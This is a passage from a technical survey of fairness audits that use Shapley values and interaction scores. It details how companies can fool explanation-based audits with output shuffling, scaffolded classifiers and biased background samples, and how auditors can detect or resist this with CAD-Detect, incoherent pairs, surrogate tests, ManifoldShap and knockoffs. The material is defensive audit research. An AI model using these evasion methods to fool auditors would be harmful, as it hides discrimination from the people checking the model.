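Kumar and colleagues propose a warning sign that covers interactions of all orders. Their Shapley residual for a feature is zero only if the feature adds the same amount to every coalition. The models $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $x_1+2x_2x_3$ both give Shapley values of 1, 1 and 1 for the input (1,1,1) when the features are independent with mean zero. The residuals of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are zero in the first model but not in the second. An auditor can use a large residual as evidence that a Shapley value leaves out an effect, even one that involves many features. Calculating the residual exactly requires the value of $v$ for every coalition, and a manipulation that leaves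 those values unchanged does not change the residual.

### Shuffled outputs

If a model scores each input separately, any manipulation that changes the explained applicant's output also changes $v$, because $v(N)$ is that output. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) avoids this with a scorer whose outputs depend on who else is in the batch. The attacker is a broker that hosts someone else's model and doesn't need access to its training data.

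The underlying model ignores the protected feature. The broker runs it on a batch of people and then redistributes the scores among them. If a woman scores 0.8 and a man 0.6, the broker can swap their scores and the average is still 0.7. In Dominance, the harshest version, every man ends up above every woman. In Mixing, a coin biased towards men decides whether each successive score goes to a man or a woman. In Swapping, the broker goes down the ranking once and exchanges the scores of any woman and the man directly below her.

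Yuan and Dasgupta's proof rests on the fact that $v(S)$ is an average. If the protected feature $j$ belongs to the coalition, every hybrid input has the applicant's value for it, and the broker has no groups to sort by. If $j$ is outside the coalition, the hybrids have different values and the broker may shuffle their outputs, but the sum stays the same. Because the underlying model ignores $j$, both cases involve the same $M$ outputs $y_1,\dots,y_M$, and

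$$v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}y_m-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}y_{\pi(m)}=0$$

where $\pi$ is the broker's reordering. Feature $j$ never changes $v$, so its Shapley value is zero.

The result extends to interactions. The shuffled scorer has the same $v$ as the honest one at every coalition, so all four indices give the two scorers identical scores. Every pair or larger group that includes $j$ scores zero, because adding $j$ never changes $v$. Yuan and Dasgupta did not test higher-order Shapley values, which they name as a subject for future work.

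The proof assumes that the broker shuffles each coalition's outputs separately. SHAP's documentation describes the model as a function that takes a matrix of many samples, and an explainer could put hybrids from several coalitions into one matrix. Shuffling would then move outputs from one coalition's average to another's and change $v$. This may be why real SHAP software partly detected the attack.

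On German Credit, Yuan and Dasgupta used a base model that scored applicants only on their loan rate as a percentage of income, and applied Dominance by gender. Gender ranked first at least once, which would not have happened if the proof had held for the software.

| Part of the ranking shuffled | Gender ranks first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 67.1% | 7.4% | 13.4% |
| Top 15% | 1.7% | 25.8% | 13.7% |

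A broker who cares only about the best-ranked applicants, such as those who will receive an offer, can therefore avoid most of the detection.

In a test on graduate admissions, the base model gave equal weight to two exam scores and a university rating, and the protected feature was research experience. Yuan and Dasgupta averaged the size of each feature's attribution over 100 students. Research experience ranked last of the four whenever the Mixing coin favoured one group with a probability below 0.7. A single pass of Swapping left the SHAP attribution for research experience near zero. But SHAP also gave research experience a sizeable attribution when the Mixing coin was fair and so favoured neither group, which means a high score did not always indicate bias.

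In a hypothetical audit of a diabetes model, the auditor rejected any model in which a protected feature was among the ten most important or had an attribution above 0.05. The auditor detected one combination of attacks with SHAP and another with a group fairness check. Three other combinations passed both checks.

Linear SHAP, a variant that assumes a linear model with independent features, assigns the protected feature whatever part of an applicant's score the other features do not explain. For a shuffled scorer, that part is $f'(x)-f(x)$, the score she received in the batch minus the score the model would give her alone. An auditor can measure the same gap without an explainer by submitting her record once alone and once in a mixed batch. Yuan and Dasgupta agree that consistency checks could expose the attack, but expect it to go undetected in ranking systems and continually updated models,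 where a person's score may change for legitimate reasons.

### Scaffolds and biased backgrounds

A scaffold changes $v$ at most coalitions, because the hybrids follow the decoy rule, and the Shapley values change with it. But if the company claims that the decoy rule is its whole model, and the detector is perfect, the scaffold's scores differ from the claimed model's only by the uniform offset. When the two rules differ by the same amount $d$ on the applicant as on the average background row, the offset disappears from the Shapley values, but every pair's SII still gains $2d/(n-1)$. In that case, only interaction scores could distinguish the scaffold from the claimed model.

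Biased background sampling leaves $v(N)$ unchanged but changes $v$ at other coalitions. Companies would normally use it to shrink a Shapley value, so Shapley values and interaction scores would both change. But in the three-feature XOR example, by calculation, the reweighted background moves each pair's score from −¼ to 0 while every Shapley value stays at −1/6. A pair score of zero looks harmless, so to notice the manipulation, the auditor would need pair scores from a background sample that the company did not choose.

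## Whether extra queries expose a scaffolded model

A published test for scaffolds works with about 1,000 hybrids, and an ordinary SHAP audit already submits far more than that. The extra hybrids needed to estimate pair scores therefore probably add little to detection, even though they give a scaffold more chances to misclassify one. Interactions do let an auditor check whether an honest model with ordinary pairwise effects could have produced a suspicious result.

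### Comparing outputs on real and hybrid inputs

Carmichael and Scheirer designed CAD-Detect to find scaffolds using only queries and a set of real records that the auditor has collected. (CAD stands for conditional anomaly detection, the search for outputs that are unusual for their inputs.)

The auditor runs the model on 90 per cent of these records and stores the outputs. For each remaining record, the auditor finds the 15 most similar stored records and checks whether the model gave them the same output. Let $d_{\text{same}}$ be the distance to the farthest of these neighbours with the same output, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the farthest with a different output. The record's normality score is

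$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

If all 15 neighbours have the same output as the record, $d_{\text{other}}$ counts as infinite and the score is 1. If none of them do, the score is 0.

The auditor then runs the explainer on the remaining records, collects the hybrids it creates and scores them in the same way. A scaffold applies its biased rule to the stored neighbours, which are real, but its decoy rule to most hybrids. A hybrid's output therefore often differs from its neighbours' outputs, which gives it a low score.

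CAD-Detect plots the cumulative distribution of the scores for real records and for hybrids, and subtracts the area under the first curve from the area under the second. Between 0 and 1, the area under such a curve equals one minus the mean score, so the gap is simply the mean score of the real records minus that of the hybrids. These are the gaps for SHAP:

| Dataset | No attack | Scaffold, one decoy feature | Scaffold, XOR of two |
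|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| German Credit | −0.05 | 0.12 | not tested |
| Communities and Crime | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separated the five attacks from the three models without an attack. Over ten trials, the gaps had standard deviations of 0.01 or less. A threshold near the middle of the range would be safest, because the gaps at both ends vary by about 0.01. For LIME, only thresholds of 0.11 to 0.12 worked, because its random noise creates inputs so unlike real records that even models without an attack had gaps of 0.07 to 0.11.

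Carmichael and Scheirer found these ranges on the same datasets they used to evaluate the method, so a threshold of 0.06 might not work for a new model. Each model without an attack was also just a simple biased rule that used a single feature, so the results do not show how often CAD-Detect would wrongly flag a neural network or random forest that has not been attacked.

On COMPAS, adding more hybrids mainly made the gap more consistent from run to run, and its variance levelled off above about 1,000 hybrids. Explaining the whole test set produced millions of them. An exact SHAP explanation of one applicant with ten features and 100 background rows already gives the auditor more than 100,000 outputs, so the extra queries for pair scores would hardly improve this test. Adding reference records also made little difference, as the scoring method did almost as well with 10 per cent of the COMPAS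 data.

A companion method, CAD-Defend, tries to repair the explanation by discarding hybrids with low normality scores and drawing new ones until the explainer has enough. On COMPAS, SHAP then ranked race among the most important features again. Nobody appears to have tried this with pair scores. Filtering could make even a purely additive model show an interaction if it removes different background rows from each of the four coalition values used to compute a discrete derivative.

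### The chance of catching a missed hybrid

The argument that more queries make attack detection easier rests on a simple calculation. If the detector misses a share $q$ of hybrids, and each miss is independent of the others, then $m$ hybrids include at least one miss with probability

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

| Share of hybrids missed | 100 hybrids | 1,000 hybrids | 10,000 hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
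| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A hundred times as many queries can raise the chance that a scaffold's detector misses at least one hybrid from 1 to 63 per cent, but only if the detector is almost perfect. The published detectors were less accurate. Carmichael and Scheirer report their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real records and the share of hybrids classified correctly. Against SHAP, it was 0.82 on COMPAS, 0.71 on German Credit and 0.85 on Communities and Crime. With one decoy feature, the scaffolds agreed with their biased rules on 93, 83 and 97 per cent of real records, respectively. If a scaffold's two rules agree half the time by chance, these figures imply that the detectors missed 22 to 24 per cent of hybrids. At a miss rate of 22 per cent, the chance of at least one miss among ten independent hybrids is 92 per cent, and an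 ordinary SHAP audit would contain thousands of misses.

In practice, the detector's misses are not independent. All the hybrids for one applicant share some of the applicant's values, and all those built from one background row share some of that row's values. If the background row is a retired 67-year-old whose record resembles the applicant's in most respects, many hybrids of the two will look realistic. The detector in the published scaffolds is also deterministic, so resubmitting a hybrid gives the same result.

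Suppose, as an extreme case, that the detector misses every hybrid built from 1 per cent of the background rows and catches all the rest. A random sample of 100 rows has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of those rows. Evaluating all 1,024 coalitions instead of 11 does not change that chance, because every coalition uses the same rows. Most of the extra queries for pair scores vary only the coalitions, so an auditor looking for misses should also vary the applicants and background rows.

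### Recognising a miss

A miss is useful only if the auditor can recognise it. The model returns a 0 or a 1 without indicating which rule produced it, so the auditor needs another output to compare it with.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, studied this problem for companies that explain their own decisions. A nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour can tell one of them that his white shoes were the reason. Nobody can disprove this from a single refusal, but they can if someone else in white shoes gets in. The equivalent for a model is an incoherent pair, two inputs that match in every legitimate feature but receive different decisions. A deterministic model that ignores the sensitive features can't produce such a pair.

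Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit to see how common such pairs are. They took 50 applicants and replaced each one's sensitive features with those of the other 49. Replacing one feature changed the decision in 0.27 per cent of cases for sex and marital status, 1.40 per cent for age, 1.86 per cent for employment and 2.27 per cent for foreign status. Replacing all four at once changed it in 4.25 per cent.

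They conclude that a tester needs between 160 and 2,555 pairs to be 99 per cent confident of finding an incoherent one. But by the formula for independent misses, these numbers give 99.9 per cent confidence, and 107 to 1,704 pairs are enough for 99 per cent. Finding no incoherent pair does not prove that a model is fair.

The published scaffolds should be much easier to catch this way, because their biased rules use only the sensitive feature. Suppose this feature has two values, the decoy rule ignores it, and the detector correctly classifies real applicants' records as real. The auditor changes only the sensitive feature in one applicant's record. If the detector still classifies the record as real, the biased rule reverses its decision. If it classifies the record as fake, the decoy rule produces the output, which changes whenever the two rules give different decisions for this applicant.

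If the rules disagree about half of all applicants, the calculated share of applicants whose output changes is $(1+q)/2$, where $q$ is now the miss rate for these altered records. Even with a perfect detector, the chance that ten applicants all keep their original outputs is only 0.1 per cent. If any output changes, a company that claims to ignore race would have to explain why. The auditor would need only 20 queries for this test.

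This check is less useful if the company admits to using the sensitive feature a little. With a perfect detector, changing any other feature that the decoy rule ignores has the same effect as changing race, because it also triggers the decoy rule. The auditor can see that something is wrong but not how much of the decision depends on race.

### When more hybrids return only the decoy

An exact explanation with ten features and 100 background rows takes 102,301 model runs. With a perfect detector, only one of those runs returns the biased rule's output, or 101 if the scaffold also treats the unmodified background rows as real. Querying more hybrids gives the auditor a more precise description of the decoy rule.

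According to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), earlier work on other black-box audits also found that better query strategies cannot fully compensate for a company that manipulates its answers, but an auditor can detect the manipulation with a private, labelled reference dataset. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes mixing a few verification queries into the audit, so that the auditor detects manipulation as soon as the company alters its answer to one of them. Real records would not work as verification queries against a scaffold, because the scaffold gives its true decisions on them. The auditor would need hybrids and a trustworthy source for the deployed model's outputs on them.

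*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) argues that an auditor cannot tell from queries alone that a developer has edited a model's parameters, although an auditor with access to the code and training data can. Access to the code would also expose a scaffold, since the detector and both rules are part of the program. But CAD-Detect shows that queries can be enough to expose a scaffold when the auditor has real records for comparison.

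Larger bursts of related queries may also be easier for a model's owner to recognise.

Estimated pair scores are also noisier than estimated Shapley values. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) analyzes sampling error by splitting a Shapley value into two averages, one over coalitions with the feature and one over coalitions without it, and adding their variances. A pair score combines four such averages, so its error has four variances to add.

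Suppose the auditor can evaluate $B$ coalitions, divides them equally among these averages, and each value has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard errors are then (a calculation)

$$\text{Shapley value: }\sqrt{2\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{B/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt B}\qquad\qquad \text{pair: }\sqrt{4\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{B/4}}=\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt B}$$

The pair's standard error is twice as large. The variance formula in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* gives the same factor for estimators that reuse each coalition for every score, if the auditor draws coalitions in proportion to their weights in the score. The factor changes when some averages are noisier than others, which is why Kolpaczki and colleagues give each stratum its own variance.

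A scaffold's offset is only slightly larger for pairs than for single features, which is not enough to make up for the larger standard error of pair estimates. With ten features, the uniform offset can reach 0.100 for each Shapley value and 0.111 for each pair's SII. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the budget is 1,000 coalitions, the offset is 3.2 standard errors for a Shapley value but only 1.8 for a pair. The auditor would need about 3.2 times as many coalitions to detect it as clearly in one pair. Exact scores do not have this disadvantage because they have no sampling error.

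### Pairs that should not interact

An auditor can look for the uniform offset in places where an honest model would score exactly zero. If the company says its model ignores a feature, the auditor only needs to vary that feature alone, because any change in the output disproves the claim.

Pair scores are useful when the company admits to using both features but says that they do not interact. Suppose it publishes a points system in which income and length of employment each add to a credit score. Both features will have non-zero Shapley values, and the auditor may not be able to tell whether these include an offset. But the pair's interaction score should be zero. If an ideal scaffold uses this points system as its decoy rule, the interaction score equals the uniform offset instead.

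The auditor must run this test on the credit score itself, before the company turns it into a yes-or-no decision. A cut-off creates interactions even in a points system with no scaffold, because an applicant may need points from both income and employment to reach it.

Averaging the pair scores over many applicants reduces the noise but can cancel the signal. If the two rules have the same average output on the background, an ideal scaffold's offset for a yes/no model is positive or zero for applicants with an output of 1 and negative or zero for those with an output of 0. The auditor should therefore reverse the sign of the scores for applicants with an output of 0 before averaging.

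For example, suppose the company claims to use a single feature, as in the German Credit experiment, so no pair of features should interact. With ten features and rules that disagree on half the applicants, the expected sign-corrected average for each pair is 0.056. If each applicant's estimate has a standard error of 0.063, the average over 20 independent applicants has a standard error of 0.014. By this calculation, the expected average is about four standard errors from zero.

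Equal pair scores alone do not prove manipulation. The honest four-condition rule gives each pair an SII of 1/3, the same amount that an ideal scaffold with four features adds when $d=1$. Real scaffolds may not produce equal scores, because their misses are uneven. The auditor should test whether pairs that the company describes as non-interacting have non-zero scores, and treat equal scores as supporting evidence.

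### Predicting the full input from hybrids

Another test uses the jump in output between hybrids and the real applicant. The auditor fits a simple formula, called a surrogate, to the model's outputs on hybrids, uses it to predict the output for the real applicant, and compares the prediction with the actual output. An ideal scaffold fails this test whenever its two rules disagree about the applicant, because its outputs on hybrids come only from the decoy rule.

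Shapley explainers already fit surrogates. KernelSHAP's surrogate contains only single-feature effects, while *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds terms for pairs or larger groups. Both methods force the surrogate to match $v(N)$ on the full input so that the scores add up. For this test, the auditor has to remove that constraint and leave the full input out of the fit.

A surrogate without pair terms would raise many false alarms. For example, an unscaffolded model might output 1 only if $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and ignore a third feature, $c$. The applicant has $a=b=1$, and in the background data $a$ and $b$ are each 1 half the time, independently of each other.

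| Coalition | $\emptyset$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $a,b$ | $a,c$ | $b,c$ | $a,b,c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

From a starting value of 1/4, $a$ and $b$ each add 1/4 and $c$ adds nothing, so an additive extrapolation predicts 3/4 for the full input. The real value is 1, so the auditor might suspect a scaffold. A surrogate with pair terms gives $a$–$b$ an extra $1-½-½+¼=¼$ and predicts 1 exactly. Including $c$ makes $\{a,b\}$ a hybrid. With only two features, $a$ and $b$ would appear together only in the full input, and the auditor could not estimate their interaction without using that input.

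The scaffold in the earlier four-feature example still fails. Its outputs on the hybrids follow the decoy feature $u$, so the surrogate predicts 0 for the applicant, while the model outputs 1. Adding pair terms does not change this prediction, because the decoy rule has no interactions. The surrogate would need pair terms to fit an XOR decoy, which is a pairwise effect.

Missed hybrids weaken this test only gradually. If the detector misses a share $p$ of hybrids regardless of which features the explainer replaced, and neither rule has effects beyond pairs, the surrogate predicts $(1-p)h(x)+pf(x)$. The difference from the real output is $(1-p)d$, which is 0.78 when $p$ is 0.22 and $d$ is 1. A better detector leaves the auditor fewer misses to find, but it makes this difference larger and the test result clearer.

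Predicting the full input does not require estimating every unknown in a pairwise surrogate. If a model has no effects beyond pairs, then (a calculation, for three or more features)

$$v(N)-v(\emptyset)=\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i\in N}\big[v(N\setminus\{i\})-v(\{i\})\big]$$

An ordinary SHAP run may already contain every value in this formula. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains that the SHAP library first evaluates the coalitions of sizes 1 and $n-1$. It shows that these $2n$ coalitions are enough for correct Shapley values when a model has only single-feature and pairwise effects. Together with the empty and full coalitions, they are also enough for the prediction test.

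The formula holds for each background row separately, so a small background sample causes no error for an honest model with no interactions among more than two features, as long as every coalition uses the same rows. With ten features and one row, the test takes 22 model runs. In the four-feature scaffold example, the formula predicts 0 for the full input, as does the complete surrogate.

This shortcut's weakness is that it relies on near-real hybrids, which a detector is more likely to miss. In the earlier version of the four-feature example, where the detector misses exact copies of real records, the difference falls from 1 to 0.75. If the detector is otherwise perfect but the scaffold also applies the biased rule to the unmodified background rows, $v(\emptyset)$ shifts by $e$ and the difference becomes $d-e$.

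An auditor who wants to avoid near-real hybrids can fit the complete surrogate to medium-sized coalitions. This takes at least 56 coalitions, and it is where a pair explainer's extra queries are most useful. But the surrogate must then extrapolate further from the data, so any honest effect it leaves out can cause a larger error.

### Honest models with higher-order effects

A pairwise surrogate can also mispredict an honest model if three or more features act together. Bordt and von Luxburg used four datasets, including German Credit, to measure how many features typically act together in several kinds of model. Generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, had no interactions. Gradient-boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers did, to very different degrees. One random forest that predicted income relied on interactions among many features.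 The nearest-neighbour classifier also had a very high degree of interaction, although it tended to be less accurate than the additive model.

An unscaffolded random forest could therefore fail the surrogate test for many applicants. Adding terms for larger groups would reduce these false alarms but take more queries. With ten features, a surrogate has 176 unknowns if it includes groups of up to three and 386 if it includes groups of up to four. The added terms also make the prediction more sensitive to individual missed hybrids, because it combines more coalition values with positive and negative signs.

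Small background samples can also produce false interaction effects, which an auditor could mistake for a scaffold's pair offsets. Bordt and von Luxburg tested a checkerboard function whose only effect involved either three or seven features together. When they used too few samples to estimate $v$, false effects appeared for smaller groups of features. Using up to one million samples, they could estimate the three-feature effect precisely. They could reliably detect the seven-feature effect but not estimate its size precisely.

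In some cases, an auditor can't distinguish an honest model from a scaffold using $v$ alone. Suppose an honest model approves only applicants who meet ten conditions. The applicant being explained meets all ten and the background rows meet none, so $v(N)$ is 1 and every other value is 0. A scaffold whose decoy rule rejects everyone has the same values if its biased rule approves this applicant and rejects the background rows. To distinguish them, the auditor has to query other real applicants and see whether the model approves people who fail some of the ten conditions.

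### Setting a threshold

Since honest models can also fail the surrogate test, the auditor needs to know how large their errors usually are. The auditor can train several honest models on similar data, run the same test on many applicants, and set the threshold above nearly all of the models' errors. These models should be the same type as the company's, but with only black-box access, the auditor may have to take the company's word for what type it uses. A company that falsely claims to use a random forest would get a looser threshold than one that claims to use an additive model.

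Testing every pair also raises the risk of false alarms. Ten features form 45 pairs. If the auditor tests each pair at the 5 per cent level and the tests are independent, an unscaffolded model without interactions has a 90 per cent chance of failing at least one. The tests are not independent in practice, because the estimators use the same coalitions for every pair, but testing many pairs still makes a false alarm more likely.

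The auditor can divide the 5 per cent among the 45 pairs, as with the four tests for a biased background sample. Each pair is then tested at the 0.11 per cent level, so its score must be about 3.3 standard errors from zero to count as significant. With the same 1,000-coalition budget and noise as before, that threshold is 0.21, and the auditor would usually miss the scaffold's offset of 0.111.

The auditor can avoid most of this loss by choosing one combined statistic in advance, such as the sign-corrected average over all pairs that the company says do not interact, or the average size of the surrogate's error over a fixed list of applicants. The auditor should choose the applicants at random, because a company that supplies them could pick those on whom its two rules agree. A scaffold that uses its decoy rule only some of the time would be harder to detect with any of these tests, and Carmichael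 and Scheirer leave that case open.

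## Replacing absent features more realistically

A scaffold works only while hybrids look artificial, so an auditor can counter it by keeping unrealistic hybrids out of the value function $v$, or by filling in absent features with values that fit the rest of the record. Both remedies change only $v$, so they can be used for pair scores as well as for Shapley values. For pair scores, however, they make correlations in the data look like interactions in the model.

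### Conditional replacement

The observational value function described earlier uses realistic inputs, because it replaces absent features with values that fit those in the coalition. Most of the literature calls this conditional replacement, and calls the ordinary SHAP method marginal replacement. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) discusses three ways to estimate the conditional version.

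The simplest method is to average the model's outputs on real records that match the applicant on every coalition feature. If each of the applicant's values is unique in the data, as exact incomes often are, the only match is the applicant's own record. Then $v(S)=f(x)$ for every coalition except the empty one, so all features get the same Shapley value and all pairs get the same score. With $D=f(x)-v(\emptyset)$, calculation gives a Shapley value of $D/n$ for each feature and an SII of $-D/(n-1)$ for each pair. An honest model would therefore produce the same kind of uniform scores as an ideal scaffold.

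Another way is to train a second model that predicts the first model's output from a record with some features masked. The auditor then queries the company's model only on real records, so a scaffold's detector has no hybrids to detect. But Yeh and colleagues prove that the best fit to a finite dataset is the average over matching records, so a very flexible second model has the same flaw as that average. They also warn that changing the second model's training objective can alter the explanation while the measured error stays low. The auditor, not the company, should therefore train this model.

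The third way is to sample from an estimated conditional distribution. This takes about 10 to 100 model runs per coalition, no more than an ordinary background sample requires. But every coalition needs its own distribution, and ten features have 1,024 coalitions.

### Weighting hybrids by how common they are

Yeh and colleagues propose multiplying the model's output on each hybrid by $p$, the density of the data at that point. With a single background row $z$, their joint baseline value function is

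$$v(S)=f(x_S,z_{N\setminus S})\;p(x_S,z_{N\setminus S})$$

A retired 24-year-old has a density close to zero, so it hardly matters what the model outputs for one.

They also define robustness to model changes where data are sparse. Suppose two models, $f_1$ and $f_2$, satisfy $|f_1-f_2|\,p\le\delta$ at every point, so their outputs may differ widely where data are rare but only slightly where data are common. A value function is $T$-robust if its values for the two models differ by at most $T\delta$ for every coalition. The joint baseline is $T$-robust with $T=1$, which follows directly from its formula. Marginal and conditional replacement are not $T$-robust for any fixed $T$.

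This method's weakness is that it explains $f\times p$ instead of the model $f$. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives an example with two independent standard normal features and the model $f=e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density $p$ contains the factor $e^{-x_1^2/2}$, which cancels the model exactly. As a result, $x_1$, the only feature the model uses, scores zero, and $x_2$ gets all the credit.

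The density can also create interactions. Suppose a model approves everyone, so its output is always 1. On each of two independent yes/no features, 80 per cent of people share the applicant's value, and the background row has the opposite value. The pair's interaction score is $0.64-0.16-0.16+0.04=0.36$, although the model uses neither feature.

### Discarding unrealistic hybrids

Taufiq and colleagues' own method, ManifoldShap, leaves the outputs unweighted but ignores hybrids outside a chosen region $Z$. This region should cover the data manifold, the part of the input space where real records lie. With marginal replacement, and writing $x_{S,m}$ for the hybrid built from background row $m$, the value function is

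$$v_Z(S)=\frac{\sum_m f(x_{S,m})\,\mathbf 1[x_{S,m}\in Z]}{\sum_m \mathbf 1[x_{S,m}\in Z]}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 for hybrids inside $Z$ and 0 for the rest. CAD-Defend, the method of Carmichael and Scheirer, also discards unlikely hybrids. For ManifoldShap, the auditor can define $Z$ with an out-of-distribution detector like the one inside a scaffold, or estimate the density and keep every point above a threshold $\epsilon$. With such a threshold, ManifoldShap is $T$-robust with $T=1/\epsilon$. A lower threshold admits more hybrids and weakens the guarantee.

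Taufiq and colleagues add a definition that suits scaffolds better, because it does not limit how much the models differ outside $Z$. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in $Z$, the value of every coalition should differ by at most $T\delta$. ManifoldShap satisfies this with $T=1$, since it averages only over points in $Z$. Conditional replacement does not satisfy it, because $v(\emptyset)$ is the average output over all the data, including the few records outside $Z$, where the difference can be arbitrarily large. For a yes/no model the difference cannot exceed 1, so if 1 per cent of records lie outside $Z$, they can shift $v(\emptyset)$ by at most 0.01.

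### From coalition values to scores

These guarantees limit how much $v$ can change, and therefore how much the scores can change. Let $h$ now be the largest possible change in any coalition's value, rather than the decoy rule. As with the noisy coalition values discussed earlier, a Shapley value can change by at most $2h$ and a pair's SII by at most $4h$. The limit is also $4h$ for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap pair scores, because they too are weighted averages of discrete derivatives, which contain four values each. For a group of $k$ features, the SII can change by at most $2^k h$.

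A single-feature k-SII score can change by at most $4h$, regardless of $n$. The score subtracts half the sum of the feature's $n-1$ pair scores, but that sum depends on only four coalition values, as the formula for the sensitive feature's pairs showed. Half of the sum can therefore change by at most $2h$.

The limits tighten slightly if the outputs on the applicant and on the unmodified background rows stay the same. With ten features, a Shapley value can then change by at most $1.8h$ and a pair's SII by at most $3.78h$.

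For a yes/no model, two outputs are either equal or differ by 1, so a single disagreement inside $Z$ raises $\delta$ to 1 and makes the guarantee useless. The share of affected hybrids gives a more practical limit. If a scaffold applies its decoy rule to at most 5 per cent of the accepted hybrids for any coalition, then $h$ is 0.05, a Shapley value differs from the biased rule's by at most 0.1, and a pair's SII differs by at most 0.2.

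### How well filtering worked

Taufiq and colleagues simulated a true model that used only the first of two features, whose correlation was 0.85. They then altered the model by adding five times the second feature to its output outside the densest region, which held 99.9 per cent of the data. The altered model's test error was still zero. Marginal replacement ranked the second feature as most important for more than half of the 500 points explained, compared with about 10 per cent for ManifoldShap, the lowest share of any method they tested.

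Even without the alteration, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first for 4 per cent of points. Conditional replacement did so for more than 30 per cent, an averaged version of the joint baseline for about 20 per cent, and marginal replacement for none.

They also tested scaffolds on COMPAS and Communities and Crime, with two decoy features that they deliberately correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of the 500 records in each dataset and never ranked a decoy feature first. With the other three methods, a decoy feature came first more often than race.

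This test favored ManifoldShap because the same region $Z$ determined both where the scaffold switched rules and which hybrids the explainer discarded. A real auditor does not know where the scaffold switches. A region that is too large keeps some hybrids that trigger the decoy rule, and one that is too small excludes valid evidence. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that changes inside $Z$ can still alter the scores substantially, and that accuracy falls when real records occupy only a small part of the input space.

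### Knockoffs

Instead of discarding bad hybrids, Blesch, Wright and Watson (2023), in *Unfooling SHAP and SAGE*, generate replacement values called knockoffs. Statisticians originally used these synthetic copies of features to select relevant variables. Let $X$ be a random record and $\tilde X$ its knockoff. For any set of features $A$, exchanging the values in $A$ between the record and its knockoff must leave their joint distribution unchanged:

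$$(X,\tilde X)_{\text{swap}(A)}\overset{d}{=}(X,\tilde X)$$

The knockoff must also carry no information about the outcome beyond what the record already contains.

Exchanging the set $A$ of features outside a coalition turns the record into a hybrid with the same distribution as a real record, so even a perfect detector can do no better than chance at telling the two apart.

Pair scores need this property for every set of features, because a discrete derivative uses coalitions that lack one or both members of the pair. Suppose an explainer replaces each feature separately with a value that fits the original record. For an employed 60-year-old, it might draw an age of 24, which fits being employed, and a status of retired, which fits being 60. Each replacement is plausible alone, but together they produce the retired 24-year-old again. Valid knockoffs avoid this, and one knockoff of a record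 works for all 1,024 coalitions of ten features.

However, a knockoff depends on the whole original record, including features that are supposed to be absent. This keeps the replacement values too close to the originals, so Blesch and colleagues expect smaller Shapley values. With knockoffs, the value for the empty coalition is also the average output on one applicant's knockoffs, not the average for a comparison group. Shapley values for women would therefore no longer add up to the gap between women and men, which was the auditor's reason for using them.

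Blesch and colleagues used the German Credit dataset to repeat the attack by Slack and colleagues, and explained 99 test records. Marginal replacement with ten cluster centres made the loan rate look most important. With ten knockoffs per record, gender looked most important for most applicants. The detector classified every real record correctly, so the scaffold still used its biased rule on all of them.

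Blesch and colleagues had trained that detector on hybrids made with cluster centres, so they also trained new detectors on knockoffs. Those that rarely labelled inputs as artificial left most real decisions to the biased rule but failed to hide gender. Those that used the label more readily hid gender by applying the decoy rule to many real applicants.

In a separate simulation, Blesch and colleagues attacked SAGE, which uses Shapley values to measure how much each feature improves a model's overall accuracy. The simulation used four normally distributed features and 500 repetitions. With marginal replacement, the attack succeeded once the correlation between features reached 0.5. With knockoffs, SAGE exposed the sensitive feature at every correlation from 0 to 0.9.

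### When the knockoffs are wrong

The simulation drew normally distributed knockoffs for normally distributed data, so the knockoff model had the right form. Blesch and colleagues did not test a badly fitted model. According to *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), knockoffs have the same distribution as the original features only under conditions that most realistic cases do not meet.

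Suppose a dataset has three yes/no features. The first two are independent and evenly split, and the third is always their XOR, so any two of the three are unrelated. The knockoffs in the German Credit experiment came from regressions that add up the separate effects of the other features. By calculation, such regressions would find no relationship here, so the sampler would draw each value independently and half of all hybrids would break the XOR rule. A scaffold's detector could recognise that half without misclassifying any real applicant.

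Valid knockoffs can also hide bias. Suppose every person with the relationship value "wife" in the Adult data is recorded as female. A knockoff that changed a wife's gender would create an impossible record, so a valid one must leave it unchanged. Replacing gender then never changes the output, so her gender score and every pair score involving gender are zero, whatever the model does. A model that rejects every woman would therefore pass a knockoff-based audit for these applicants, although Blesch and colleagues write that only a fair model can pass one. They do anticipate a milder form of the problem, in which a company adds correlated features to shrink the score of a sensitive one.

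### When dependence looks like interaction

Take the model $f=x_1+x_2$, which has no interaction. In the data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both are 1 for the applicant. The methods described above then give these results (a calculation):

| Replacement method | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Each Shapley value | Pair score |
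|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
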